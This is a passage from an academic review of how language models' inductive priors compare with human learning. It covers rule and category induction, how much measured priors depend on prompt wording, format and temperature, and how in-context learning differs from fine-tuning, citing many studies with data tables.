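| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 97% | 78% | not tested | not tested |
| Bayesian model | 99% | 88% | 82% | 23% |

GPT-4's final rules come from a separate run in which it had to state its rule before labelling the objects. Its accuracy fell to 93 and 69 per cent in that run. The labels nearly always agreed with the stated rule, so the rules seem to reflect how it labelled the objects. The rules tended to be long lists of features, and none of the final ones mentioned the other objects in the set.

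Under one of the true rules, an object qualified if it was the only blue circle in its set. GPT-4 instead produced the rule "small blue circle", which gave the right label for 98 per cent of the objects it had seen. The two rules disagree about a set whose only blue circle is large. This resembles the case of the two learners who agree about grey bars and disagree about red ones, but here one of the learners is a real model.

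We don't know which kind of rule people form. Piantadosi's participants described their rules, but too vaguely to compare with their answers. Loo and colleagues suggest that people, like GPT-4, might string features together instead of using the short formulas of the Bayesian model. If they do, GPT-4's odd rules would be closer to the ones people form than the correct rules are.

### How far the fit to human rule learning extends

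Loo and colleagues also compared the answers object by object, because accuracy alone can't show whether a model learns as people do. They measured how well Gemma 7B's probabilities predicted the share of people who called each object "wudsy". After they trained the model on human answers to one set of lists, its predictions explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in people's answers to new lists for the same rules, and fitted those answers better than the Bayesian model's did.

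When the researchers trained the model on the correct labels instead, it explained only 57.6 per cent, although it made fewer errors. An earlier study by Kevin Ellis found about 42 per cent for GPT-4 without any such training. A considerable part of the match therefore came from training the model on people's answers. The comparison with the Bayesian model is still fair, because that model also has settings fitted to human data. But the 84.8 per cent describes a model adapted to this experiment, not the inductive bias of a model as its developers release it.

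To test whether the training had taught the model anything general about human learning, Loo and colleagues then left out 20 of the 112 rules. The model predicted people's answers on those 20 about as well as a model trained on all the rules. However, the omitted rules shared most of their parts with the others. For example, "circle or blue, but not both" is easy to derive from its negation.

However, the trained model behaved almost exactly like the untrained one on two rules about the colour that most or fewest of the shapes have, because no rule in the training used the idea of a majority or minority. Adding the minority rule to the training raised the variance explained on the majority rule only from 0 to 22 per cent. The model stayed near chance on the rule "same colour as another object", although people learned it.

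So the resemblance to people extended to new combinations of familiar concepts but largely stopped at a new concept. All the tests used one toy paradigm, with the same prompts, shapes and yes-or-no answers. If training on human answers to 112 rules does not make a model human-like on a rule about majorities, we should not expect that training alone to make it human-like on tasks that are even less similar. Gemma 7B is a small model, though, and a larger one might already have the concept of a majority.

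### Categories that people already know

Tasks that use invented words and coloured shapes leave out most of what people know about the world. In property induction, people draw on that knowledge to decide how far a fact extends. For instance, they might be told that robins have a certain kind of bone, then asked how likely it is that all birds have it.

*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) tested eleven known regularities in how people judge the strength of arguments. The study asked 120 people and two GPT models to pick the stronger argument in pairs about mammals, birds and vehicles, using 792 pairs in total. GPT-3.5 missed many of the human patterns. GPT-4's judgments went in the same direction as people's on nine of the eleven, and the two exceptions are versions of a single pattern.

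This match is more informative because part of it involves a human error. People find "robins have it, so all birds do" more convincing than "robins have it, so ostriches do". The first argument cannot be stronger, because if all birds have the property, ostriches have it too.

But the researchers chose most of the pairs because a similarity-based theory of human judgment predicted an especially clear difference between the two arguments, so agreement on ordinary pairs could be lower. The regularities had also been in print since 1990, and GPT-4's training data may have included descriptions of them, even if most of the pairs were new.

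The two exceptions concern evidence that weakens a conclusion. People find the argument "flies have this property, so bees do" stronger than "flies and orangutans have this property, so bees do". Adding orangutans suggests that the property has nothing to do with being an insect, which makes bees less likely to have it. How much people reason this way depends on why they think someone chose those examples. GPT-4 did not reproduce the pattern. An assistant needs this kind of inference to work out what a user wants from two or three examples, and the matches on the other nine regularities would not have revealed that it was missing.

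*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* looks inside models for the process behind such judgments. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave five small models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, lists of four words from one category, such as four sports. The categories and their members came from human participants. After reading a list, the models raised the probability of other members of the category more than that of unrelated words.

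A model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that changes as the word passes through the network. The researchers measured how the last word's vector changed when the other three words came before it. They then tried to predict that change from the average of the four words' starting vectors.

A single fixed transformation, which stretches some features and shrinks others, achieved more than 80 per cent of the best possible prediction in most layers of the network. It also largely worked for categories left out of the fitting. A more flexible method, which could adjust the stretching to each list, did no better. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models mostly apply what they learned in training about the features that words in a list usually share, rather than working out which features matter for each new list.

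Word order had a large effect. When the researchers shuffled the same four words, the new vector's similarity to the old one was at most about 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A learner that ignores the order of its examples would score 1. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers measured the vector at the last word, and shuffling often changes that word. Still, the result fits Falck and colleagues' finding that these models do not update as Bayes' rule requires.

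If larger models work in the same way, a match with people on familiar categories would not reliably predict a match on unfamiliar ones. A fixed sense of which features usually matter is enough for birds and sports, because people group these consistently, but it may not be enough for categories made up for a particular purpose. In a category such as "supplies that are cheap but still safe for these patients", the relevant features depend on the situation. Lepori and colleagues warn that their results may not represent such cases, and leave them for later experiments.

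## How far the measured prior depends on prompt, format and sampling

Most comparisons so far have used one prompt or a handful. A prior reconstructed from a model's answers is P(h | I), the probability of a hypothesis h under one set of instructions and settings I. This counts as the model's prior only if it stays about the same for every I that a competent researcher might choose for the task. Otherwise it reflects the prompt as well as the model, and a match with human priors could disappear under a reworded prompt.

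### Wording and cover story

Some changes in wording should change the answer, so sensitivity to wording is a concern only when the meaning stays the same. For example, a sensible person would expect psychics to affect molecules less than proteins affect genes. GPT-4's causal priors looked similar under these two cover stories, which could mean that the priors were stable or that the model ignored the story.

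In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) try to isolate the effect of wording by varying only the instructions and keeping the model, input, sampling procedure and output format fixed. But several of their prompts deliberately draw attention to one kind of answer, such as a contradiction between two sentences. A change in the answers to these prompts would show that instructions can steer the model, which is not a defect.

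*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) comes closer to testing rewording alone. It measures how strongly sellers' cues, such as claims that many other people chose a product, influence GPT-4o when it shops for a user. Across four instructions with the same meaning, the score for the weakest popularity claim stayed between 0.6 and 0.9 per cent, while the score for the strongest ranged from 16.4 to 24.7 per cent. The four claims, from weak to very strong, always ranked in the same order. However, a cue that described the choice in terms of gains and losses scored higher than a strong popularity claim under the first wording (17.2 to 12.0) and lower under the second (14.0 to 17.7). If priors behave similarly, it is safer to rely on a match in the order of effects than on a match in their size, and even the order is unreliable when two effects are close.

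Repeating a single prompt will not reveal how much the results depend on its wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked out important genes from identical data. Two similar prompts each gave very stable selections over repeated runs, but the selections differed between the prompts. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference may be legitimate.

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave ten small open models the same questions under four kinds of prompt: a paraphrase, one with reordered instructions, one with three worked examples and one with a different framing. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst prompt for five of the models.

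| Model | Film reviews | Sentence inference | News topics | School science | Hard exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3 | 40 | 61 | 5 | 8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8 | 3 | 37 | 5 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 92 | 54 | 75 | 57 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 25 | 37 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10 | 22 | 24 | 5 | 19 |

A model that is stable on one task may not be stable on another. Qwen-2.5-3B was the most stable of the ten models on film reviews and one of the least stable on news topics. Larger models were not reliably more stable, but all ten have fewer than 8 billion weights, and today's largest systems may be more stable. The film-review and news-topic questions also have right answers. Tasks that elicit a prior use data that fit several answers equally well, so wording could easily matter more in those tasks.

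### Answer format

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed that superficial changes to a prompt's layout could greatly alter a model's accuracy. But some apparent effects of format come from the program that scores the answers. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering the school science questions, measured average accuracy fell from 80 to 14 per cent because the scoring program read only the first character, and the answers now began with words like "Let" or "Looking". Accuracy was 76 per cent when a program searched the same texts for the final answer, and 81 per cent when the models added a single answer letter to their own reasoning.

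DeepSeek-R1-7B's extreme spread in the table may have a similar cause, since it was trained to reason before answering. The same error can affect prior elicitation. If a model writes "Of the 16 fragments, about 0.7", a program that takes the first number will record a causal strength of 16.

Format can also have an effect, though in one study it mattered much less than training. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) asked 12 models to draw random numbers from a stated distribution. It compared the original prompt with one that opened with an irrelevant remark about the weather, one phrased as a question, and one that gave the distribution in JSON, a data format for programs. After training on the task, one small Qwen model had an error of 1.10 with JSON and between 0.53 and 0.73 with the other versions. But all 12 models had a lower error on their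 worst version after training than on their best version before it.

### Order of the examples

Six points on a curve can be presented in 720 orders, and the choice of order should not matter to a Bayesian learner. An experimenter can measure the effect of order by asking the same question with the points in several randomly chosen orders. Kim and colleagues list several studies in which the order of examples changed a model's predictions. In Lepori and colleagues' experiments with shuffled word lists, order had a large effect inside small models, but the results don't show how much the models' answers would change.

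The order of the answer options can also matter. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose between pronouns. The position of a pronoun in the prompt helped predict the model's choice.

Order effects are easier to deal with than wording effects because the possible orders are known, whereas the possible ways to phrase an instruction can't all be listed. Averaging over a random sample of orders largely removes the effect of order.

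### Temperature

If a model gives an answer a probability p(a) at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T the software draws it with probability

p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible answers b. Suppose a model answers "rising" or "falling" in a single token, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. At a temperature of 0.5, "rising" appears in 94 per cent of answers, and at 1.5 in 72 per cent. The weights and the prompt are the same in each case. An experimenter who can read the token probabilities can undo this part of the effect, but it is harder to undo when the model writes several sentences before answering.

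Experimenters can't vary the temperature of some current models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested 0.5 for every model, but the OpenAI reasoning models in the study accept only 1.0, and the documentation for Kimi K2.5 also lists a fixed value.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how temperature affects how closely models' answers match people's. He had nine models stand in for 85 real participants and answer two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The real participants' scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26. With GPT-3.5, one style of prompt and full demographic details, the simulated correlation was 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. A researcher who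 had tried only a temperature of 1 would therefore have reported a near-perfect match. The four values follow no trend, and with only 85 simulated participants each has a standard error of about 0.1, so some of the variation is probably chance.

Other studies found smaller effects of temperature. GPT-OSS-20B's pronoun probabilities changed only modestly between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, although their correlation with cultural stereotypes fell at the higher temperature when the prompt contained no earlier pronoun. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best temperature for Grok-4.1 depends on the prompting strategy. With a plain prompt, accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher at moderate temperatures than at 0, but that is a difference of only two of the 39 mathematics problems.

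Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, used six language models as priors over computer programs to guess a hidden program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Across combinations of four prompts and six temperatures, accuracy varied by 7 to 12 percentage points for four of the models and by 15 and 18 for the other two. These ranges are large relative to overall accuracy, which was between 17 and 34 per cent, but each combination was tested on about 100 problems, so differences of a few points are not meaningful. No prompt was best for every model.

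### Three tasks, one set of concepts

A stable prior should also stay the same across tasks that draw on the same knowledge. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. In one task, participants listed features of each item and others checked them. In another, they chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. In the last, they rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7. From each task the researchers built a map in which similar items lie close together, then calculated how much of the variation in distances on one map was explained by another map.

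| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and three-word choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Three-word choices and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

The human maps agreed even though the features came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other answers came from Americans years later. The map based on GPT-3's features accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in people's similarity ratings, but less than half of the variation in GPT-3's own ratings. So an experimenter could have found that GPT-3 matched people very well on the feature task and still predicted its similarity ratings badly.

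GPT-3's inconsistency came mainly from the rating task. Its other two tasks agreed with each other about as well as the least consistent pair of human tasks. The human ratings were averaged over ten raters, which made them steadier than one person's would be. The items also fell into only two broad groups, tools and animals, so a learner that only separates the two will already look fairly consistent.

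GPT-3 is now very old, and whether current models are more consistent is an open question. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives some reason to expect that they are. Internal representations from Llama 3 70B predicted human judgments of similarity, category membership and features, so one network can contain the information needed for all three. But the study compared these representations with people's answers, and did not test whether the model's own answers agree across tasks.

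### Stated priors and priors in use

An experimenter can also ask a model for its prior directly. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) did this for medical predictions. It asked models how much weight a linear formula should give each feature of a patient, for instance how much a history of urinary infections raises the chance of another. The models gave a best guess and a standard deviation for each weight.

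They then estimated the prior GPT-3.5 Turbo used in its own predictions. They asked it to make predictions for 25 artificial patients, without worked examples, and found the linear formula that best fitted those predictions. They repeated this five times for each of 100 rewordings, which gave a distribution of weights to compare with the stated one. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference), the gap ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary infections.

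The weights behind the predictions were often close to zero, even for features that the model's stated prior treated as informative. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model cannot use the information in its stated prior when it predicts. The artificial patients, whose features were random numbers between −5 and 5, may also have made the task too unfamiliar for the model to use that information. Both distributions cover 100 prompt wordings, so one unusual wording can't explain the gap between them. If a model's stated prior can differ from the one it predicts with, agreement between people and the stated prior doesn't establish how the model will predict. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, though, and newer ones may do better.

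The same issue arises when measuring values. A model's stated preferences are what it endorses when asked to compare two values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, and its revealed preferences are what its choices in particular situations imply. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values both ways for 24 models and computed the correlation between the rankings. They inferred revealed preferences from the models' choices in 3,000 written dilemmas, each with two possible actions.

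When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side, the correlation between its rankings from abstract comparisons and from dilemmas was about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could give these neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. The rankings excluded neutral answers. In the abstract comparisons, this removed weak preferences, but in the dilemmas it often left too few decisive choices for a reliable ranking.

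So neither 0.2 nor 0.7 is the true gap between what the model endorses and what it chooses. To predict a system that must always act, an experimenter might reasonably prefer the forced choices in the dilemmas. If the system can ask its user before acting, the frequent "depends" is the most useful result.

### People vary too, and averaging helps

It would be unfair to demand more consistency from a model than from people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes a survey in which 15 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 1 to 100. In two pairs, the prompts had the same meaning but different framings, and average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points. Only one of the two differences was statistically significant. The paper also reports that only 13 per cent of participants changed their ratings by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with that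 average difference. Morgan and Johansen's work with rocket ships is better evidence that presentation changes human results.

Human samples are noisy as well. When Cummins repeatedly split his 85 participants into two random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. A model's correlation typically differed from that of a human half by only slightly more, 0.26. But noise doesn't explain the whole spread among the models. Across all 252 combinations of model, temperature, prompt style and demographic detail, usable correlations ran from −0.40 to 0.78. At a temperature of 0, the range was the same and the standard deviation was 0.37, well above the standard error of about 0.1 for a sample of 85.

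The average over all usable combinations was 0.21, close to the human 0.26. Averaging also seems to have worked for Capstick and colleagues, who found that the stated priors changed less and less as they added rewordings. These results support using many prompts, but averaging cancels only errors in different directions. The average may also not match the result from any single prompt. If half the wordings lead a model to predict a strong positive effect and half a strong negative one, the average is no effect, which the model never predicts. The hospital's purchasing system will run on one set of instructions, so the hospital needs to know how the system behaves under those.

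### Comparing the spread with the distance

To check whether a match between the model and people depends on the prompt, an experimenter can decide beforehand how close an estimate must be to count as a match, then count how many reasonable prompts meet that standard. This works better than discounting a match whenever the spread across prompts exceeds the distance between the model and people. That rule would reject even a perfect match, because any spread exceeds a distance of zero.

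In this example with invented numbers, people give rising lines a prior probability of 0.80, and the experimenter accepts any value within 0.05 of that. Three models each answer under five prompts.

| Model | Estimates under five prompts | Average | Range | Prompts that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.79, 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 0.55, 0.80, 0.95, 0.70, 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1 of 5 |
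| C | 0.67, 0.70, 0.71, 0.69, 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0 of 5 |

A and B both appear to match people exactly on the second prompt alone, but only A does across all five. B resembles people on average, but its answers vary too much between prompts for anyone to predict its answer to a sixth from the human figure. C differs from people by more than its own answers vary between prompts, so the difference is probably real, but its answers are still more predictable than B's.

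The experimenter also has to separate the effect of the prompts from chance. If each estimate comes from 100 chains, its standard error is about 0.04, and estimates from five prompts would typically range over about 0.09 even if the wording had no effect. With 2,500 chains per prompt, that range falls to about 0.02. Ideally, people would answer under all five wordings too. If their answers ranged over 0.20, requiring a model to stay within 0.05 would make no sense.

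### When researchers choose the prompt

Researchers can make almost any model look human-like by trying several prompts and reporting the one that matches people. If each prompt has a one-in-five chance of matching by luck, ten prompts will produce at least one match 89 per cent of the time. This can happen without cheating, because researchers naturally treat the prompts that fail as badly written and keep adjusting them.

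Cummins shows how much results can depend on the set-up by rerunning a well-known 2023 study in which GPT-3 predicted American voters' answers to some survey questions from their answers to others. In the original study, the associations between questions in the simulated answers had a correlation of 0.72 with those in the voters' real answers. Of Cummins's 66 alternative set-ups, 53 gave usable results, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.84 and a median of 0.58. Most of these set-ups would look reasonable in a published paper.

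The best set-up from an earlier study can do poorly on a different task, so copying it does not solve the problem. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full background information did best on the voters, but it did worse than about three quarters of the alternative settings on the two questionnaires.

One remedy is to choose the prompt using one half of the human data and test it on the other half. On the questionnaires, the set-up that came within 0.003 of the human correlation in the first half was off by 0.381 in the second. On the larger voter sample, the correlation fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The method exposes matches that arose by chance, but it needs a fairly large human sample to find a good set-up.

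Cummins also recommends preregistration, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results. For a comparison of priors, the plan should name the prompts, the human benchmark and the standard for a match. Researchers can then report the result for every planned prompt, including failures. When some tuning is unavoidable, it helps to disclose it. Chan and Cotterell chose a prompt and temperature for each model using 100 problems that were also in their final test. They disclosed this and recalculated their main results on the other 985 problems, and no figure changed by more than 0.007.

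If every research group used the same fixed set of prompts, that would remove most of their freedom to choose prompts. But the set needs to vary how the examples are presented and what the model has to do with them. If the model always sees all the examples at once and answers with a single number, agreement across the prompts doesn't show how it would behave when it sees the examples one at a time and has to act on them.

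## Priors shown in a prompt and biases that act during training

Even well-chosen prompts show only how an already trained model responds to examples. Developers shape most of a model's behaviour through training, which has its own inductive bias. A model could therefore extend a pattern as people do when the examples are in its prompt, but differently after training on the same examples.

### Two ways to learn from the same data

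Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, compare the two kinds of learning directly. Let D be a set of examples, x a new question, y an answer and θ₀ the model's present weights. In slightly simplified notation, the model's forecasts are

in context: p(y | x, D; θ₀)

in weights: p(y | x; θ(D))

In-context learning leaves the weights at θ₀, while in-weights learning moves them to θ(D), after which the prompt contains only the question. An elicited prior describes how fixed weights respond to different examples. The bias of training is whatever determines which weights training reaches among the many that fit the examples equally well.

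Training mostly uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a tiny model scores a purchase by adding one weight if it is cheap and another if the safety office approved it. Every training example is cheap and approved, with a correct score of 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. If both weights start at 0, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at 0.5 and 0.5. If they start at 0.8 and 0, it stops at 0.9 and 0.1. A cheap purchase without approval then scores 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

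The result also depends on how the model represents its inputs. If it encodes approval as 2 instead of 1, and both weights start at 0, the weight on cheapness ends at 0.2 and the weight on approval at 0.4, so the cheap product without approval scores only 0.2. In a language model, pretraining (the initial learning from text) sets the starting weights and the internal representations.

The bias of training matters for any system that learns by imitation or reward. Suppose the hospital's developers fine-tune a purchasing model on ten thousand orders by careful buyers. Nearly all of these orders fit both "buy the cheapest" and "buy the cheapest that is safe for patients", so the bias of training determines which rule the model follows when the two conflict. The developers could first put twenty of the orders in a prompt, but this would only test how the model generalizes from those twenty before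 its weights change, and training may favor a different rule.

### Rules in the weights, examples in the prompt

In an early direct comparison, *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used ambiguous data of this kind. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on artificial objects with two features. If the features were colour and shape, the network would learn that a red circle and a red square are both "dax" and a blue square is "wug", and would then be tested on a blue circle. A learner that looks for the simplest rule would answer "wug", because colour alone predicts the name. A learner that compares whole objects would favour neither name, because the blue circle shares one feature with the red circle and one with the blue square.

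The same type of network generalized in two ways, depending only on where it stored the examples. It always followed the rule when it learned the names through training, but it split its answers evenly between the two names when it saw them only in the prompt, as a learner that compares whole objects would.

But the design alone did not determine the in-context behaviour. A network trained on prompts that required the rule also followed it in new prompts. In a test with words for colours and shapes, a language model with 70 billion weights also followed the rule in context to some extent, while a model with 1 billion weights hardly did.

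The contrast comes only from networks that had never learned a language, because Chan and colleagues did not test how the large model would generalize after training on the objects. Griffiths and colleagues argue that pretraining can give a network entirely different inductive biases than training from scratch does. Chan and colleagues' experiment shows that the two kinds of learning can differ, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning a current language model would produce rule-based generalization.

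### The same facts, read or trained

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same documents either in the prompt or as training data. They then asked it questions that the documents answered only indirectly.

One set of documents described fictional celebrities, giving the name before the description. For example, one said that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In the test, the model saw a description and had to favour the right name over three wrong ones. With the documents in its prompt, it was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, whereas guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. The training data also described other celebrities before naming them, and the fine-tuned model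 always chose one of those names. It had apparently learned which names tend to come at the end of a sentence.

The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller in the other tests. Prompting had only a modest advantage on reversed comparisons between invented things ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). Its advantage was large on syllogisms such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", though fine-tuning also did better than chance. The richest test covered 110 categories of animals and objects, and kept the real relations between them but used invented words for everything. Fine-tuning got some reversals right in this test, perhaps because other facts in the documents supported the same conclusions. When the documents gave only one fact about a category, both methods did badly.

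The results also depended on the model and the words. In a smaller version of Gemini, fine-tuning worked better than putting the data in the prompt on some questions, including syllogisms. The larger model's in-context answers were clearly less accurate when nonsense words replaced the celebrities' names. For the largest sets of documents, the prompt contained only an eighth of them, so the data in the prompt only approximately matched the fine-tuning data.

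The weights could store the reversed facts. When the researchers had a model read the documents and write out what followed from them, then added these statements to the training data, fine-tuning worked as well as prompting and often better. Training on the original documents alone failed because gradient descent could fit them without reaching weights that supported the reversal. An experimenter who tested only the prompt would have credited the model with a human-like ability to reverse facts, which the model fine-tuned on the original documents lacked.

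### Learning an invented language

Questions like these favour information in the prompt, because a model can look back at a sentence there and reason about it. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) used a task without facts, based on grammars that generate strings of digits or other symbols. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, up to 1,024 strings from one grammar. The models had to tell new valid strings from strings with one error. The score is the probability that a model rates a random valid string as more likely than a random faulty one, so guessing gives 0.5.

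Given enough strings (512, for example), every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With at most 32 strings in the prompt, model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Fine-tuning usually did better even when both methods had the same number of strings, and its lead grew as that number increased. The choice of symbols also affected in-context learning more than fine-tuning. With the same grammar, performance was worst for symbols that were rare in pretraining. A prior elicited with strange made-up tokens may therefore partly reflect the tokens.

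Ghosh and colleagues then tested the models on grammars with one to five changed rules. Fine-tuning and in-context learning performed equally, and both did well only on the grammar with one changed rule. But on a natural-language test of whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning generalized better to unfamiliar material.

Two learners can have equal scores but different biases. For example, two forecasters who give heads probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 will do equally well on average with a fair coin, even though they disagree about every flip. To compare the biases more directly, the researchers measured whether the same strings were easy or hard to predict under both kinds of learning. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the models were given more strings.

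They conclude that the biases are similar while the model has only partly learned the language and diverge later. This fits the measurements, but the early similarity may have a simpler explanation. After a few examples, both versions are still close to the same pretrained model, so they share most of its expectations about which strings are likely. They diverge once the examples have had a large effect. This makes it harder to forecast training from a prompt, because experimenters elicit priors with few examples, while developers fine-tune with many.

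### When the labels contradict their meaning

Reversed labels show how strongly a model's expectations persist when the examples in a prompt contradict them. For *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a team at Google gave models film reviews and other texts with every label swapped, so that an enthusiastic review was labelled "negative". Each prompt had 16 examples per label. The team scored the answers by the labels' usual meanings, so a model that adopted the swap would score well below 50 per cent.

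The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with normal labels to 22.5 per cent with swapped labels. Accuracy for GPT-3 models fell no lower than about chance, and smaller models in other families barely changed their answers. Accuracy for Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 per cent, but Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with further training on instructions, never scored clearly below chance.

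A strong prior alone probably does not explain the small models' behaviour. Suppose one label in ten is wrong anyway. Each reversed example is then nine times as probable if the labels have swapped meanings as if they have not. A Bayesian learner who started out believing a swap was a million times less probable than normal labels would favour the swap after seven such examples, and these models saw 32. The small models probably could not learn the new pairing from a prompt at all. They also did much worse than large models when the labels were arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar".

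That explanation doesn't work for Flan-PaLM, which learned arbitrary labels better than PaLM did. Its instruction tuning seems to have made it rely more on what labels normally mean. The comparison is good evidence that post-training can change an elicited prior, because the two models share their pretraining.

Later results disagree about how hard it is for small models to learn swapped labels from a prompt. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using up to eight examples. With swapped labels, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on two collections of film reviews fell from over 90 per cent to 47 and 48 per cent. The paper reports an "override rate" of zero and concludes that prompts cannot override the meaning of labels in models of this size. But an answer counts towards that rate only if it matches both the true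 label and its opposite, which is impossible, so the rate would be zero for any model. The accuracies show that the examples stopped the model from labelling reviews as it had before, but did not teach it to use the swapped labels.

More examples might have completed the change. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a language model learned swapped labels for financial news, though it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with little more than a billion weights made some progress on tasks with swapped labels. So a prior that persists after eight examples may change after more. Krishna Kumar recommends fine-tuning for tasks with unusual labels, and gradient descent can keep changing the weights until the model fits them.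 Even if no prompt of ordinary length can shift a preference, training may still be able to.

### People who learn a rule or memorize answers

People also learn some things by working out a rule on the spot and others by gradually storing answers. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) tested whether people divide their learning between these two methods as transformers do. The study compared 530 people with tiny two-layer transformers trained from scratch.

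On each trial, a person saw a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, with one of the pictures repeated in the centre. The correct digit was always three steps clockwise from that picture in the ring. Nobody told the participants this, but they got feedback after every answer. They could work out the rule or memorize which digit went with which picture. In the tests, they could answer correctly for a new picture only by using the rule, and for a familiar picture surrounded by unrelated new ones only by using memory, apart from lucky guesses. The table gives the share of correct answers, which would be about 10 per cent by guessing.

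| Learners | Pictures during training | Test of the rule | Test of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | All equally common | 86% | 7% |
| People | A few very common | 17% | 97% |
| Transformers | All equally common | Near 100% | About 10% |
| Transformers | A few very common | About 10% | Near 100% |

Both people and networks learned rules when their training was varied and memorized when it was repetitive. The experiment gave the same result with a second group of people. When half the trials were varied and half repetitive, 34 per cent of people and about 62 per cent of the networks learned to do both.

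People who saw the varied trials before the repetitive ones applied the rule better than those who saw them in the opposite order, and both groups remembered the pictures equally well. The transformers, however, forgot whichever strategy they had learned first. A model trained in stages may therefore not retain earlier learning the way a person would.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, explain how learning from context can affect learning through weight changes in the same network. When the network can already predict the answer from its context, it makes smaller errors, so gradient descent changes its weights less than when it fails. Their network reproduced a known human pattern: people learn simple rules better when examples of one category come together, and learn categories without a simple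 rule better when the examples are mixed. But the researchers had first trained the network on simple rules with grouped examples, which partly built in the match.

Similar conditions cause each kind of learning to develop in people and in machines. But neither study compares how people and a pretrained language model extend ambiguous examples after each kind of learning. In the picture experiment, everyone who learned from the ring learned the same three-step rule. People and machines could memorize under the same conditions and still generalize differently from what they memorized.

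### When a prompt could forecast the result of training

The best reason to expect a connection is that the same pretraining produced both the model's answers to a prompt and the starting point for further training. If a model represents safety approval strongly, that feature will probably influence its answers to a prompt, and gradient descent will also tend to give it more weight, as in the purchasing calculation. This shared origin would make human-like answers to a prompt evidence about how the model generalizes after training. That evidence should be most reliable when the training is brief and the question is which of several familiar features the model will rely on. It was unreliable for the celebrities, where the model succeeded by rereading a sentence in the prompt that the fine-tuned model no longer had.

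A model's initial preferences also limit what reward training can strengthen, because a model can be rewarded only for answers it produces. If it gives the safe order with probability 0.001 in some situation, and training samples 200 answers there, the safe order has an 18 per cent chance of appearing at least once. Training on worked examples can avoid this limit by supplying the safe order directly.

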